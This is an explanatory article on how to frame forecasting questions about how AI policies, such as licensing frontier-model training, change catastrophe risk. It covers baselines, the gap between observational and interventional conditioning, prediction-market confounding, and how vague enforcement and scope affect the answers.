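# Specifying baselines, enforcement and scope in questions about how policies change AI risk

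## What a policy-conditional risk question asks

A policy-conditional risk question asks how likely a harmful outcome is if a government adopts, or does not adopt, a stated policy. Researchers have asked specialists and experienced forecasters such questions about nuclear war, and now ask similar panels about artificial intelligence. They usually ask for two probabilities, one with the policy and one without it, and interpret the difference as the policy's effect on the risk.

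Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, notes that there is little empirical evidence on whether AI could cause a catastrophe, so experts often fall back on their best guesses. People in the field call these guesses "p(doom)". Answering a policy-conditional question means making two such guesses and subtracting one from the other.

### Conditional probability and the risk shift

A conditional probability is the probability of one event given that another has happened. Suppose a town keeps a record of 100 winter days. Ice covered the main road on 20 of them, and on 5 of those 20 days somebody crashed. On the 80 days without ice there were 4 days with a crash. For a day picked at random, the probability of a crash is 9 in 100. Given ice, it is 5 in 20, or 25%; given no ice, it is 4 in 80, or 5%. In symbols, with the bar standing for "given":

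P(crash | ice) = P(crash and ice) / P(ice) = 0.05 / 0.20 = 0.25

To condition on ice is to set aside the 80 days without it and count again among the days that remain.

The overall figure of 9% is an average of the two conditional ones, weighted by how often ice occurs (0.2 × 25% + 0.8 × 5%). A forecaster's overall probability of an AI catastrophe similarly includes the chance that the government adopts the policy in question. The figure for icy days is 16 percentage points higher than the figure for all days and 20 points higher than the figure for days without ice, so the size of the difference depends on which baseline is used.

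For a policy, the quantity of interest is the risk shift:

risk shift = P(catastrophe | policy) − P(catastrophe | baseline)

The forecaster compares the risk in a world with the policy to the risk in a world without it, which is the baseline. If she estimates the risk at 8% with the policy and 10% under the baseline, the risk shift is −2 percentage points. A negative shift means she expects the policy to lower the risk.

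Some researchers ask for a ratio instead. In *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) asked nuclear experts and forecasters with strong track records how much each of six policies, if implemented, would change the probability that nuclear weapons kill at least 10 million people before 2045, relative to their starting estimate. The ratio makes it easier to compare people who disagree about the total risk, but it hides differences in the absolute change they expect. A forecaster who goes from 10% to 5% and one who goes from 1% to 0.5% both say that the policy halves the risk, but the first expects a reduction ten times as large in percentage points, and a government has to weigh the reduction in percentage points against the policy's cost.

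A forecaster can check the town's record for the icy road, but no record exists of a hundred worlds with an AI law and a hundred without. She has to imagine both groups, so her estimate depends on which worlds come to mind when she reads the question.

### Who asks, and for what decisions

The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs long surveys of experts and skilled forecasters, lists "conditional policy forecasts" among its main lines of work and says it uses them to identify the most promising policies. Metaculus, a platform where people forecast public events, held a workshop with the policy team of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, to find the actions most likely to steer AI towards a good future. Research organisations also use Delphi panels, in which experts answer in several rounds and may revise their answers after seeing the group's. *Legal and Policy Approaches to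 Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) reports on a RAND panel of 24 US-based experts, which aimed to find the legal and policy measures that best reduce the probability of an AI-induced catastrophe.

Legislators could use the answers to choose between bills, and philanthropists to choose what to fund. But a funder also needs to know how much a grant would change a policy's chance of adoption. Williams and colleagues asked how likely each policy was to come about, and how likely it would become if somebody spent $500 million on getting it implemented. A funder can use those figures to make a rough estimate of a grant's effect on risk. If a policy has a risk shift of −2 points, and a grant raises the chance of adoption by 10 points, the grant's expected effect is a reduction of 0.2 points. The estimate becomes less reliable the more the policy that the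 grant would bring about differs from the one the forecasters had in mind.

A forecast can also help a regulator decide when to act, even if it doesn't show what to do. In *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, the economist Jason Abaluck (2026) proposes that AI systems with access to the laboratories' internal records estimate the probability of specific disasters if current plans continue, and that a high estimate trigger regulatory oversight. He concedes that forecasts of how various regulations would change the risk would in principle be more relevant to decisions, but he sets them aside because they would depend heavily on the details of the regulation. Anyone who wants to know what a particular law would do has to deal with this difficulty.

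### The licensing question

Consider a question that a survey might well contain:

> What is the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2050 if the United States requires licences for training frontier AI models?

A licensing requirement would be contrary to current policy but is no longer a remote possibility. The White House's executive order of June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, includes a section that sets up a voluntary framework for developers and states that nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing of new models. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced bills that would go much further. Both went to committee and neither has become law, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. Democrats then won both houses of Congress in November, but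 Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, judge that the shape of any federal effort on AI is still unclear. A forecaster who reads the licensing question today could have any of several quite different proposals in mind.

They differ even on which models they cover. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) describes frontier models as "the largest and most capable systems". A law needs a more precise definition, and drafters often base it on the amount of computation used in training. Casar's bill, as The Standard describes it, starts at 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a figure that the head of a new department would adjust every year. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill on oversight of the largest developers, starts at 10²⁶, ten times higher, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*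 (2026). The AI Kill Switch Act sets its threshold in dollars. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), it covers models trained with more than $100 million of computing, but if the operator offers the system to others, the system must also have earned at least $500 million in the previous year. Under the White House order, officials set the threshold with a classified test of a model's ability in cyber operations.

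"Licence" is no clearer, as news reports of the Sanders and Casar proposal show by describing different permission requirements. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports that advanced systems would need federal approval before deployment. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* also reports this, but adds that companies would need authorisation to develop or distribute such models. Wilkins (2026) refers to permission for training in the headline *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*. The reports are compatible, since a law can require permission at more than one stage. But a forecaster who has read only the first will probably assume that laboratories could train any model without permission and would need approval only to release it. If the danger arises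 during training, or from models that a company uses only internally, that regime would reduce risk far less than one that requires permission to train.

The bill that Sanders and Casar summarise in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would halt advanced AI development until a new agency has rules and review processes in place, and would ban superintelligent systems outright. Someone who answers the licensing question with this bill in mind is estimating the effect of a pause and a ban as well as a licence.

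Other proposals attach the licence to somebody else. Under the FRONTIER Act, the government would license the independent organisations that assess AI companies, but not the developers themselves (WLRN, *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, 2026). Representative Pramila Jayapal would license the company through a charter modelled on the oversight of national banks, which the company would have to renew every ten years (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies*, 2026). A careful reader should rule out both because the question says "training". That still leaves several policy versions, meaning specific ways in which a policy described in general words could be put into practice.

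"Catastrophe" has no single definition either. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, forecasters considered both a catastrophe in which AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years and a smaller "harm event" with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Delphi study of 272 experts, gives more than 1 million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses as examples of a catastrophic outcome. The death thresholds therefore range from 50 deaths to roughly 800 million, a tenth of the world's population. A cyberattack that costs $150 billion and kills nobody is a catastrophe by the Delphi study's examples but falls far short of the 10% standard, and a licensing regime might do much more to prevent one kind of catastrophe than the other.

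Abaluck lists five components that every conditional forecast must specify, and asks for the same precision as a contract on Polymarket or Kalshi, where people bet real money on future events. The licensing question is much less precise than that.

| Component | Abaluck's example | The licensing question |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | OpenAI deploys GPT-7 with general access for programmers before June 1, 2028, without enhanced biosecurity safeguards | The United States "requires licences for training frontier AI models" |
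| Outcome and severity | An AI-assisted biological incident that kills at least 1 million people | "An AI catastrophe", with no threshold |
| Outcome horizon | By June 1, 2029 | "By 2050" |
| Where the harm counts | Anywhere in the world | Not stated |
| Part played by AI | The harm would not have happened without access to GPT-7, or that access contributed substantially | Not stated |

Even a question with all five components in place would yield one probability. A risk shift needs a second, and for that the question must also name a baseline. With this addition, and leaving aside the meaning of "licence", "frontier" and "catastrophe", the sentence leaves at least these points to the reader:

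- The comparison world. The forecaster may compare licensing with a future in which Congress does nothing more about AI, with one in which it passes some other law instead, or with the future she expects anyway, in which licensing has some chance of arriving.
- The legal and practical state of the rule. Congress may have passed it, it may be legally binding, developers may obey it, and inspectors may back it with penalties. "Requires" could suggest any of these.
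- The places it binds. The sentence names the United States and is silent on Chinese and European developers, and on an American company that trains its models abroad.
- The start date. A licensing rule that begins in 2028 would cover most of the period to 2050; one that begins in 2045 would cover about five years.
- Whether adoption is news or an act. Congress might pass a licensing law because something frightening had just happened, and then the news of its passage could raise a forecaster's estimate even if she thinks the law itself lowers the risk.

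### Disagreement about the world and disagreement about the question

Williams and colleagues retell a well-known story from 1961, when the US Joint Chiefs of Staff put the chance that the Bay of Pigs invasion would succeed at 30% and advised President Kennedy that it had "a fair chance". He reportedly took this to mean that the odds were good. The story is usually told to show that advisers should give numbers. Numbers make the answer precise, but the question can still be vague, and two people who both write "6%" under the licensing question may have estimated the probability of different things.

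When two forecasters give different answers, then, there are two possible explanations. They may disagree substantively: they have the same law and the same baseline in mind, and differ over what would happen, for instance over whether a licensing office could recognise a dangerous training run in time. Or the disagreement may be interpretive, in that each has answered a different question. The two kinds often occur together. Suppose that two forecasters would give the following risk shifts, in percentage points, if somebody spelled out the law for them:

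| | Licensing with inspections and penalties | A licensing statute that no agency enforces |
|---|---|---|
| First forecaster | −4 | −1 |
| Second forecaster | −3 | 0 |

The question doesn't say whether the law would be enforced. The first forecaster assumes inspections and answers −4, while the second assumes no enforcement and answers 0. They would differ by only 1 point if both assumed inspections or both assumed no enforcement, so the other 3 points of the gap come from the question's wording. Someone who saw only their answers might take the first for a believer in regulation and the second for a sceptic.

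Matching answers can also hide a disagreement, which is harder to notice. Two forecasters may both answer −2, one assuming strict enforcement and the other assuming the statute goes unenforced. If the second would have answered −5 for strict enforcement, they disagree by 3 points about how much a working licensing system can change the risk. Similarly, if half of a panel has one law in mind and half another, it is hard to say which law the panel's median describes.

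Evidence can narrow a substantive disagreement, such as evidence on how well inspectors detect violations or how readily developers move abroad. It won't settle an interpretive disagreement, which needs a definition. A researcher can find out which kind she has by writing out both readings of the question and asking every forecaster for an estimate under each one.

It is sometimes hard to tell whether two forecasters disagree about the world or have interpreted the question differently. Suppose one expects that Congress would never pay for enough inspectors, and the other expects that it would. If both take the question to mean "Congress passes a licensing law, and then whatever follows, follows", they have a substantive disagreement about American politics. But if one of them takes "requires" to mean that the question assumes enforcement, they have answered different questions, and the same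 two numbers mean something else. A researcher cannot tell from the numbers alone which has happened, so she has to ask the forecasters what they assumed or fix the assumption before they answer.

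## What "without the policy" can mean

The licensing question doesn't specify what to compare licensing with, so a forecaster has to choose among three reasonable baselines. Depending on her choice, she could report that licensing lowers the risk by 3, 5 or 8 percentage points, even though her beliefs about AI and Congress are the same in each case.

### Three baselines

The non-adoption baseline covers every possible future in which the government does not adopt this policy. In some of those futures Congress passes a weaker law, in some the laboratories agree on rules among themselves, and in some nobody does anything.

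The expected-path baseline is the future as the forecaster now expects it, including the chance that the government adopts the policy. She uses this baseline when she gives her overall probability of a catastrophe.

The frozen baseline is a future in which existing measures stay in place and nobody adds new ones, while developers keep building more capable systems. It needs a date, because a baseline frozen in May 2026 leaves out the voluntary framework in the White House's June order, and one frozen in December includes it. The 2026 Delphi study's phrase "business as usual" could mean either the frozen baseline or the expected path.

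Suppose a forecaster gives licensing a 40% chance of adoption. She puts the risk of a catastrophe at 6% with licensing, 11% without it and 14% if nobody adds any new measures at all. Writing C for a catastrophe, her expected-path forecast is the average of the first two figures, weighted by the chance of each:

P(C) = 0.4 × 6% + 0.6 × 11% = 2.4% + 6.6% = 9%

| Baseline | Risk under the baseline | Risk with licensing | Risk shift |
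|---|---|---|---|
| Expected path | 9% | 6% | −3 points |
| Non-adoption | 11% | 6% | −5 points |
| Frozen | 14% | 6% | −8 points |

The first two rows are related by a formula. Write A for adoption and ¬A for non-adoption. The overall risk is

P(C) = P(A) × P(C|A) + (1 − P(A)) × P(C|¬A)

Now subtract P(C|A) from both sides. On the right, P(A) × P(C|A) − P(C|A) equals −(1 − P(A)) × P(C|A), so

P(C) − P(C|A) = (1 − P(A)) × (P(C|¬A) − P(C|A))

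The reduction measured from the expected path equals the reduction measured from non-adoption multiplied by the chance that the policy is not adopted. In the example, this is 0.6 × 5 = 3 points. If the forecaster came to think that adoption was 90% likely, the reduction from the expected path would fall to half a point, even though she had not changed her mind about what licensing does, because her overall forecast would already include most of its benefit. Similarly, two forecasters who agree about the effects of licensing but disagree about how likely Congress is to adopt it will report different reductions from the expected path.

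The same formula lets a researcher work out a conditional probability that nobody asked for. Dynomight (2022), in *Prediction market does not imply causation*, does this with an online market about the war in Ukraine, where people bet points instead of money. (Dynomight is a pseudonymous blogger who writes about statistics.) The bettors put the chance that somebody would launch a nuclear weapon in combat in 2022 at 6%. They gave NATO a 5% chance of declaring a no-fly zone, and put the chance of a launch at 18% if it did. The chance of a launch without a declaration must then be

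(6% − 0.05 × 18%) / 0.95 = 5.1% / 0.95 ≈ 5.4%

Because a declaration was unlikely, comparing the 18% with the expected path (6%) gives nearly the same result as comparing it with non-adoption (5.4%). The two comparisons can differ greatly when a policy has a good chance of passing.

The right baseline depends on the decision. A legislator about to vote needs the non-adoption baseline, because she is choosing between futures with the law and futures without it. A funder needs it too. If a grant raises the chance of adoption from 40% to 50%, it lowers the overall risk by a tenth of the 5-point shift, from 9% to 8.5%. A funder who used the 3-point figure would estimate the grant's effect at 0.3 points, and one who used the 8-point figure would estimate 0.8.

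The frozen baseline is useful for comparing several measures from a common starting point. But it overstates what a single measure would add in practice, since other people would probably act if that measure failed.

### Substitution

In the example, the risk is 3 points lower without licensing than in the frozen future because when one policy fails, something else may take its place. Suppose a substitute appears in half of the futures without licensing and lowers the risk to 8%, while in the other half nothing replaces licensing and the risk stays at 14%. The average risk is then 11%. Licensing lowers the risk by 8 points in the futures where nothing would have replaced it, but by only 2 points in those where a substitute would have appeared.

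Voluntary commitments could substitute for licensing, as could a different law, such as a state statute or a federal law that licenses auditors rather than developers. The better the forecaster expects these substitutes to work, the less she will think licensing adds. If she reads that laboratories are keeping their voluntary commitments, she might lower her estimate of licensing's effect, even though she has learned nothing about licensing.

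The substitute can also be the same policy a few years later. The economist Robin Hanson has long argued that organisations should let betting markets guide their decisions. People would bet on some measure of success in two markets, one for if a proposal passes and one for if it fails. Hanson notes in *Futarchy Details* that the two prices will be close together if traders expect the organisation to adopt the proposal soon even after rejecting it now, so the gap might be too small to justify adoption. He proposes that the organisation first consider committing not to adopt the proposal for a long time if it fails in the coming round.

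A question about a law has the same problem. Suppose Congress votes down licensing in 2027. The forecaster sees a 70% chance that a later Congress passes it, in which case the delay leaves the risk at 7%, and a 30% chance that it never passes, in which case the risk is 11%. The risk after a defeat in 2027 is then 0.7 × 7% + 0.3 × 11% = 8.2%. Passing the bill in 2027 would make the risk 6%, which is 2.2 points lower. If the baseline in the question had been "if the United States does not adopt licensing at any time before 2050", the forecaster would have compared 6% with 11% and answered 5 points.

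Adopting a policy can also displace other measures. If Congress passes a licensing law, laboratories may drop their voluntary commitments and states may lose interest in passing their own laws. A forecaster who assumes that all these other measures would still happen will underestimate the risk with the policy in place.

### Baselines in official impact assessment

Government agencies have long had to decide what to compare a proposed rule with when they estimate its costs and benefits. In the United States, their guidance is Circular A-4, from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the President's executive office. In November 2023, OMB (2023) announced a new edition to replace the one from September 2003. Agencies applied the new edition to proposed rules from March 2024, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*. OMB rescinded it in February 2025 and went back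 to the 2003 text.

The 2003 edition tells agencies to measure a rule against their best assessment of how the world would look without it. They should consider how markets will change, which other rules are expected and how well firms comply with existing ones. If several baselines are reasonable and the choice matters, they should consider reporting results against more than one. This is a non-adoption baseline, which can include other measures that would take the rule's place.

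Under the European Commission's Better Regulation guidelines, analysts should use a dynamic baseline, which projects how a problem would develop if the EU took no new action, given existing policies and expected changes in technology and markets. This projection holds EU policy fixed while other conditions change, so for EU measures it resembles the frozen baseline. Suppose the Commission assessed a licensing rule and expected the EU to pass a weaker law without it. On a strict reading of "no new action", analysts would leave out the weaker law, and the licensing rule would look more effective than it does against a non-adoption baseline. Neither government uses the expected path. An agency deciding whether to issue a rule has no reason to average over its own decision.

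Written guidance doesn't guarantee a clear baseline. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, graded US agencies' analyses of 72 rules from 2008 to 2010 on how well they described the likely state of the world without federal intervention, both at the time and in the future. The average score was 2.4 out of 5. Four analyses scored zero because the baseline was unclear or missing, and 15 scored one because the agency asserted a baseline without analysis or evidence. The grades are old and partly a matter of judgement. But the analysts were specialists with a single rule to consider and instructions on baselines, whereas a survey respondent has only a sentence to work from, and about a quarter of the analyses still had no justified baseline.

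### Adoption as news and adoption as an act

Even if a question names its baseline, a forecaster can understand the condition in two ways. On the observational reading, she estimates how likely a catastrophe is given that we learn the government adopted the policy, which statisticians write as P(C|A). On the interventional reading, she estimates how likely a catastrophe would be if somebody put the policy in place and left the causes of adoption as they are, which they write as P(C|do(A)).

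The two can differ because a government's reasons for adopting a policy may be related to the risk. Suppose there is a 30% chance of a warning incident, such as an AI system causing serious damage before it is stopped. The government adopts the policy with probability 80% after an incident and 10% otherwise. An incident is also a sign that AI is more dangerous than people had thought, so the risk of a catastrophe without the policy is 20% if there has been an incident and 5% if there hasn't. The policy cuts the risk by 30% in either case, to 14% and 3.5%.

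It is easiest to follow the calculation by imagining 100,000 possible futures.

| | Number of futures | Risk in each | Catastrophes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident, policy | 24,000 | 14% | 3,360 |
| Incident, no policy | 6,000 | 20% | 1,200 |
| No incident, policy | 7,000 | 3.5% | 245 |
| No incident, no policy | 63,000 | 5% | 3,150 |

On the observational reading, the forecaster looks only at the futures in which the government in fact adopts the policy, and then only at those in which it doesn't:

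P(C|A) = (3,360 + 245) / (24,000 + 7,000) = 3,605 / 31,000 ≈ 11.6%

P(C|¬A) = (1,200 + 3,150) / (6,000 + 63,000) = 4,350 / 69,000 ≈ 6.3%

The policy lowers the risk by 30% in every future, but it looks harmful because the risk is 5.3 points higher in the futures with the policy than in those without it. An incident has happened in 77% of the futures with the policy but in only 9% of those without it, so the comparison is mostly between dangerous futures with the policy and safer ones without it.

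On the interventional reading, she imagines the policy in all 100,000 futures and then in none of them. Incidents remain as common as before:

P(C|do(A)) = 0.3 × 14% + 0.7 × 3.5% = 4.2% + 2.45% = 6.65%

P(C|do(¬A)) = 0.3 × 20% + 0.7 × 5% = 6% + 3.5% = 9.5%

Now the policy lowers the risk by 2.85 percentage points, which is 30% of 9.5%. A legislator needs these numbers. A funder who relied on the observational ones would conclude that paying for a campaign for the policy makes a catastrophe more likely.

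Observational figures can also exaggerate the benefit of licensing. Suppose careful governments are more likely to adopt it, and also more likely to fund safety research and respond well in an emergency. Adoption would then be evidence of lower risk, but mostly for reasons other than the licence. So a researcher who knows only that her panel answered observationally can't tell whether to adjust the risk shift upwards or downwards.

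The formula that links the expected path to non-adoption holds only for the observational figures. In the incident example, the overall risk is 7,955 catastrophes in 100,000 futures, or about 8%. Adopting the policy in every future would lower this by 1.3 points, to 6.65%. With the interventional figures, the formula would give a reduction of 0.69 × 2.85, or about 2 points. This is too high because the government mostly adopts the policy after an incident, when it lowers the risk by 6 points, and rarely adopts it otherwise, when it lowers the risk by 1.5. The expected path therefore already includes more than half of the possible benefit, although the chance of adoption is only 31%.

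For the same reason, a researcher who calculates a missing probability by subtraction, as in the no-fly-zone example, gets an observational probability. Bettors gave a nuclear launch a much higher chance if NATO declared a no-fly zone. Dynomight thinks they probably expected NATO and Russian planes to clash. But a declaration might also have been evidence that NATO's leaders were more aggressive than people thought and likely to take other risks, so the same prices would be consistent with a no-fly zone that had no effect on the chance of a launch.

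### Whether conditional forecasts can guide decisions

Forecasters have argued about this problem mainly in connection with Hanson's proposal, which he calls futarchy when an organisation or a government uses it to govern itself. In a conditional market, traders get their money back if the condition isn't met. A trader who bets on what happens if Congress passes a law therefore gains or loses only if it passes, and she would lose money if she ignored why it passed. So even a perfectly accurate market price is an observational probability.

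*Prediction Markets are Confounded*, a blog post from 2015, gives an example in which the choice between two presidential candidates doesn't affect the risk of a nuclear attack on the United States, yet the risk is 1 in 3 given that one of them wins and 1 in 4 given that the other does. A voter who relied on a prediction market would choose the second candidate, even though this wouldn't reduce the risk. In the example in Dynomight's 2022 essay, the outcome influences the policy. Rising emissions frighten voters, who demand a climate treaty, so traders expect higher emissions if the treaty becomes law even though they think it does nothing.

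*Futarchy's fundamental flaw* (Dynomight, 2025) argues that the problem remains even if the market itself makes the decision, with no hidden motives behind it. In its example, there are two coins, each with its own market. When trading ends, somebody tosses the coin with the higher price and pays a dollar for heads, and traders in the other market get a refund. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B is a trick coin that either always or never lands heads, with a 59% chance of "always". Coin A is slightly better, but a trader should pay more for coin B, because other traders may find out which kind it is. If it always lands heads, they will push the price up and she wins. If it never does, the price will fall and she gets her money back.

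A user of the prediction site Manifold then set up such a market, with coin B's true nature to be announced a day before trading ended. The price of coin B rose to about 90%, as the site's newsletter reports in *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*. The newsletter defends futarchy by arguing that the example is contrived, because traders know the exact odds, somebody reveals the answer before the market closes, and the market decides automatically. It compares the flaw to gerrymandering, which is a real problem for elections but can be limited with care.

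Hanson agrees that conditional and causal estimates can differ. In *Decision Selection Bias*, he constructs a case in which traders' best information favours dismissing a company's chief executive while the conditional prices favour keeping him. He says he designed it as a worst case and that the problem is rare overall. It arises only when the decision-maker has different information from that in the prices. In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, he says the problem occurs when new information comes out after traders set a price but before somebody makes the decision. He accepts that the coin B price is badly biased and says organisations should avoid this order of events.

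He suggests they can do so by announcing the time of the decision just before it comes and by letting insiders trade. If nobody knows when the decision will come, the organisation can hold a series of markets, each with "wait" as one of the options.

The remedy works in the incident example. Suppose Congress decides tomorrow, based on what everybody already knows. The incident hasn't happened yet, so it can't influence the vote, and it is still 30% likely whether or not Congress adopts the policy. The risk is then 6.65% given adoption and 9.5% given rejection, the same as the interventional figures.

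But survey questions about AI policy usually look more like the case Hanson warns against. A panel answers questions in 2026 about a law that Congress might pass at any time in the next several years, and an incident may well come first. The features that the Manifold newsletter calls contrived don't help much here, because information will arrive before the decision and the bias appears whether or not anybody knows the exact odds.

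Even when the date is fixed, a decision can reveal hidden motives or knowledge. Dynomight's example is a billionaire who buys a company and, according to rumour, hates its chief executive. If he fires the executive next month, traders will suspect that he also means to ruin the company and expect a lower share price, even if the executive is terrible. Governments also know things about AI that forecasters don't, such as the results of the classified cyber test under the White House's June order. If Congress rushed through a licensing law after a secret briefing, an outsider would be right to worry more.

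Changing how a market pays traders cannot solve this either. Dynomight offers a proof that no payout rule will always lead traders to bid their true beliefs if the market refunds them whenever the price closes below a threshold. Suppose two traders agree that a market has an even chance of going ahead and that, if it does, a coin will land heads 70% of the time. They disagree about the cases in which the market cancels: one thinks the coin would have landed heads 40% of the time, and the other thinks 10%. Overall, one puts the chance of heads at 55% and the other at 40%. Yet both get a refund in exactly the cases they disagree about, so they will pay the same price under any such rule.

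In the incident example, a bet on what happens with the policy refunds traders in the 63,000 futures with neither an incident nor the policy, so its price can't show what the policy would have done in those futures.

Random decisions break the link between a policy and the reasons for adopting it. Dynomight suggests rolling a 20-sided die. If it lands on one chosen number, a coin toss decides and the bets count. Otherwise, traders get their money back and the decision-maker does as she likes. Hanson would have an organisation randomly reject about 5% of the changes it would otherwise accept. This does less harm than adopting bad proposals at random, but he says it ensures a good estimate only for the world without the change. Neither scheme is realistic for a national AI law.

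Researchers can also look for decisions that are nearly random. Hanson has proposed election markets that count only if the vote is nearly tied. Researchers could similarly ask about a licensing bill that passes or fails by one vote. Dynomight objects that a close result may have effects of its own, such as riots over a disputed election, and a law that passed by one vote might be easier to repeal than one with broad support.

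Another remedy is to ask separate questions for each situation. In the incident example, the forecaster would give four probabilities, 14% and 20% after an incident and 3.5% and 5% without one, and both pairs would clearly show the policy's benefit. Dynomight describes the same design for markets, with a recession in place of the incident, but doesn't like it. The researcher has to define the recession and include everything that affects both the decision and the outcome, but nothing that the decision affects. For instance, if licensing would drive some developers abroad, a researcher who asked separately about futures with and without such moves would hide part of licensing's effect.

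In a survey, unlike in a market, researchers can ask directly for the interventional figure. They can tell forecasters to suppose that a coin toss tomorrow will decide whether the policy takes effect, so that adoption gives them no evidence about the state of the world. Nobody has to toss the coin, because no payout depends on the result. However, no event will ever show whether the forecasters were right, and the researchers have to trust that they followed the instruction.

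The choice of reading also matters for Abaluck's proposal to let AI forecasts trigger regulation. He would open the laboratories' internal records to the forecasting systems, which is close to Hanson's advice to give forecasters the information that decision-makers have. The regulation would be a pause that ends once the probability of disaster "given resumption" has fallen for a fixed period. On the observational reading, this condition could be circular. If the regulator allows work to resume only after a thorough audit, resumption is evidence that the auditors found it safe. The forecast risk could therefore be low while the laboratory is still dangerous. The regulator needs to know what would happen if work resumed today, with the laboratory as it is.

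Abaluck set aside forecasts of a regulation's effect because they depend heavily on its details. The incident example avoids this difficulty only by assuming that the policy cuts the risk by 30%. A real forecaster would have to estimate that figure herself, which requires knowing what the law required, whom it covered and whether anybody enforced it.

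## What "with the policy" can mean: enforcement, countries and dates

Epidemiologists have had a similar problem estimating how much obesity raises the risk of death. Hernán and Taubman (2008), in *Does obesity shorten life?*, objected that the many studies of this question don't specify which interventions on body weight they compare. People can lose the same amount of weight through exercise, diet or liposuction, and the method may affect how long they live. So nobody can say how many lives weight loss would save without specifying how people would lose the weight. Similarly, a forecaster who estimates the risk "with licensing" needs to know which licensing law to assume.

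### Well-defined interventions

Hernán and Robins (2024), in the textbook *Causal Inference*, illustrate the problem with a man, Zeus, who gains 20 kilograms between the ages of 35 and 40. In one universe he gains the weight by exercising less, and he dies of a heart attack at 49. In another he gains it by eating more and has no fatal heart attack before 50. The question "What would gaining 20 kilograms do to Zeus?" is too vague, because either outcome could be the answer. The effect of a weight-loss pill is easier to define, because Zeus can take the pill without anyone specifying his diet or exercise.

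"Licensing" is more like the weight gain than the pill, since the proposals in Congress would license different activities and organisations.

Even detailed instructions can omit something that affects the results. Hernán and Robins imagine two trials of an operation, with the same written protocol and identical groups of patients. The protocol doesn't specify which surgeon operates on whom. In one trial, experienced surgeons take the high-risk patients and almost nobody dies. In the other, surgeons are assigned regardless of risk, and many high-risk patients die after inexperienced surgeons operate on them. Likewise, two administrations could get different results from the same licensing statute if one sent its best inspectors to the most advanced laboratories and the other sent whoever was free.

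No description is complete, and none needs to be. A study of running needn't specify whether people run clockwise or anticlockwise round the park, since experts agree that this makes no difference. Hernán and Robins want enough detail that "no meaningful vagueness remains", and concede that experts can judge this only by what they know at the time. A question about a licensing law can surely omit the design of the certificate but not the power to inspect laboratories. Other details are harder to judge, such as whether a licence covers a single training run or everything a company trains in a year. If a researcher leaves this out because they think it makes no difference, a forecaster who disagrees will have to guess.

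Some researchers reject the requirement. *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* objects that it would stop epidemiologists from treating obesity or high blood pressure as causes, which much successful work in the field does. In *Does Obesity Shorten Life?*, the computer scientist Judea Pearl (2018) argues that obesity has a well-defined effect however a person came to be obese. He imagines Nature changing only the amount of fat in somebody's body. Knowing the effect of that change would be useful even though no doctor can make it. For instance, if smoking had no effect on cancer, we could conclude that higher cigarette taxes wouldn't lower cancer rates. Similarly, if safety reviews could never identify a dangerous model, no licensing law could lower the risk by requiring them.

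But a forecaster who answers a policy question has to predict what a law would do in practice, including its side effects. Pearl reports the philosopher Nancy Cartwright's objection that a real policy may change many things besides its target, some of them unforeseen. He replies that his methods can handle such a policy as long as the researcher describes it in her model. He also accepts that a partly specified action, such as exercising for at least half an hour a day, has a range of possible effects unless the researcher adds assumptions. "Requires licences" is also a partly specified action, so both sides of the disagreement about obesity would want to know more about the law.

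### An average over policy versions

A forecaster can turn a range of effects into one number by weighting the effect of each policy version by how likely that version is. *Causal inference under multiple versions of treatment* (VanderWeele and Hernán, 2011) discusses a patient who can decide whether to have surgery but can't choose her surgeon. The relevant result for her is the average over the surgeons who might operate. This average may also matter for health policy, since the best surgeon can't perform every operation.

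A legislator who votes on a licensing bill is in a similar position. She can choose the law, but not the officials who will apply it ten years later. A forecaster who doesn't know which version would come about should therefore answer with a weighted average:

P(C | policy) = Σ weight(v) × P(C | v)

Here v is a policy version, weight(v) is the probability that adopting the policy would lead to that version, and Σ means the sum over all versions. The weights sum to 100%.

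The figures in this example, and in the later ones about countries and dates, are invented. Two respondents think the risk of a catastrophe is 10% without a licensing rule, and they agree about the risk under each version of the rule. One of them has no idea how seriously the government would take enforcement, so she spreads her weights across the versions.

| Version | Risk | Her weight | Weight × risk |
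|---|---|---|---|
| No agency ever applies the rule | 10% | 50% | 5.0% |
| Developers obey it weakly | 8% | 30% | 2.4% |
| An agency enforces it fully and developers obey | 4% | 20% | 0.8% |
| Total | | 100% | 8.2% |

She answers 8.2%. The other respondent assumes full enforcement, perhaps because of the word "requires" in the question, and answers 4%. Compared with the 10% baseline, she seems to expect licensing to reduce the risk by 1.8 percentage points and the other respondent seems to expect a 6-point reduction, even though they agree about every version of the policy.

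The average also doesn't show how much a good regulator could reduce the risk. Raising the chance of full enforcement from 20% to 30%, and lowering the chance of a dead letter from 50% to 40%, would cut the risk by another 0.6 points, a third of the reduction the first respondent expects from passing the law.

The non-adoption baseline is also an average, over futures with and without substitutes for licensing. The baseline can be simpler in medicine. *Estimating conditional survival benefit for the allocation of scarce resources*, a study of liver transplants, has to allow for donor livers of different quality but treats going without a transplant as having only one version. VanderWeele and Hernán point out that a treatment can be better on average than the alternative even though the best version of the alternative, which doctors rarely use, would be better than every version of the treatment.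 Similarly, a forecaster could expect licensing to be better than the average future without it and still think that well-audited voluntary commitments would work better than any licence.

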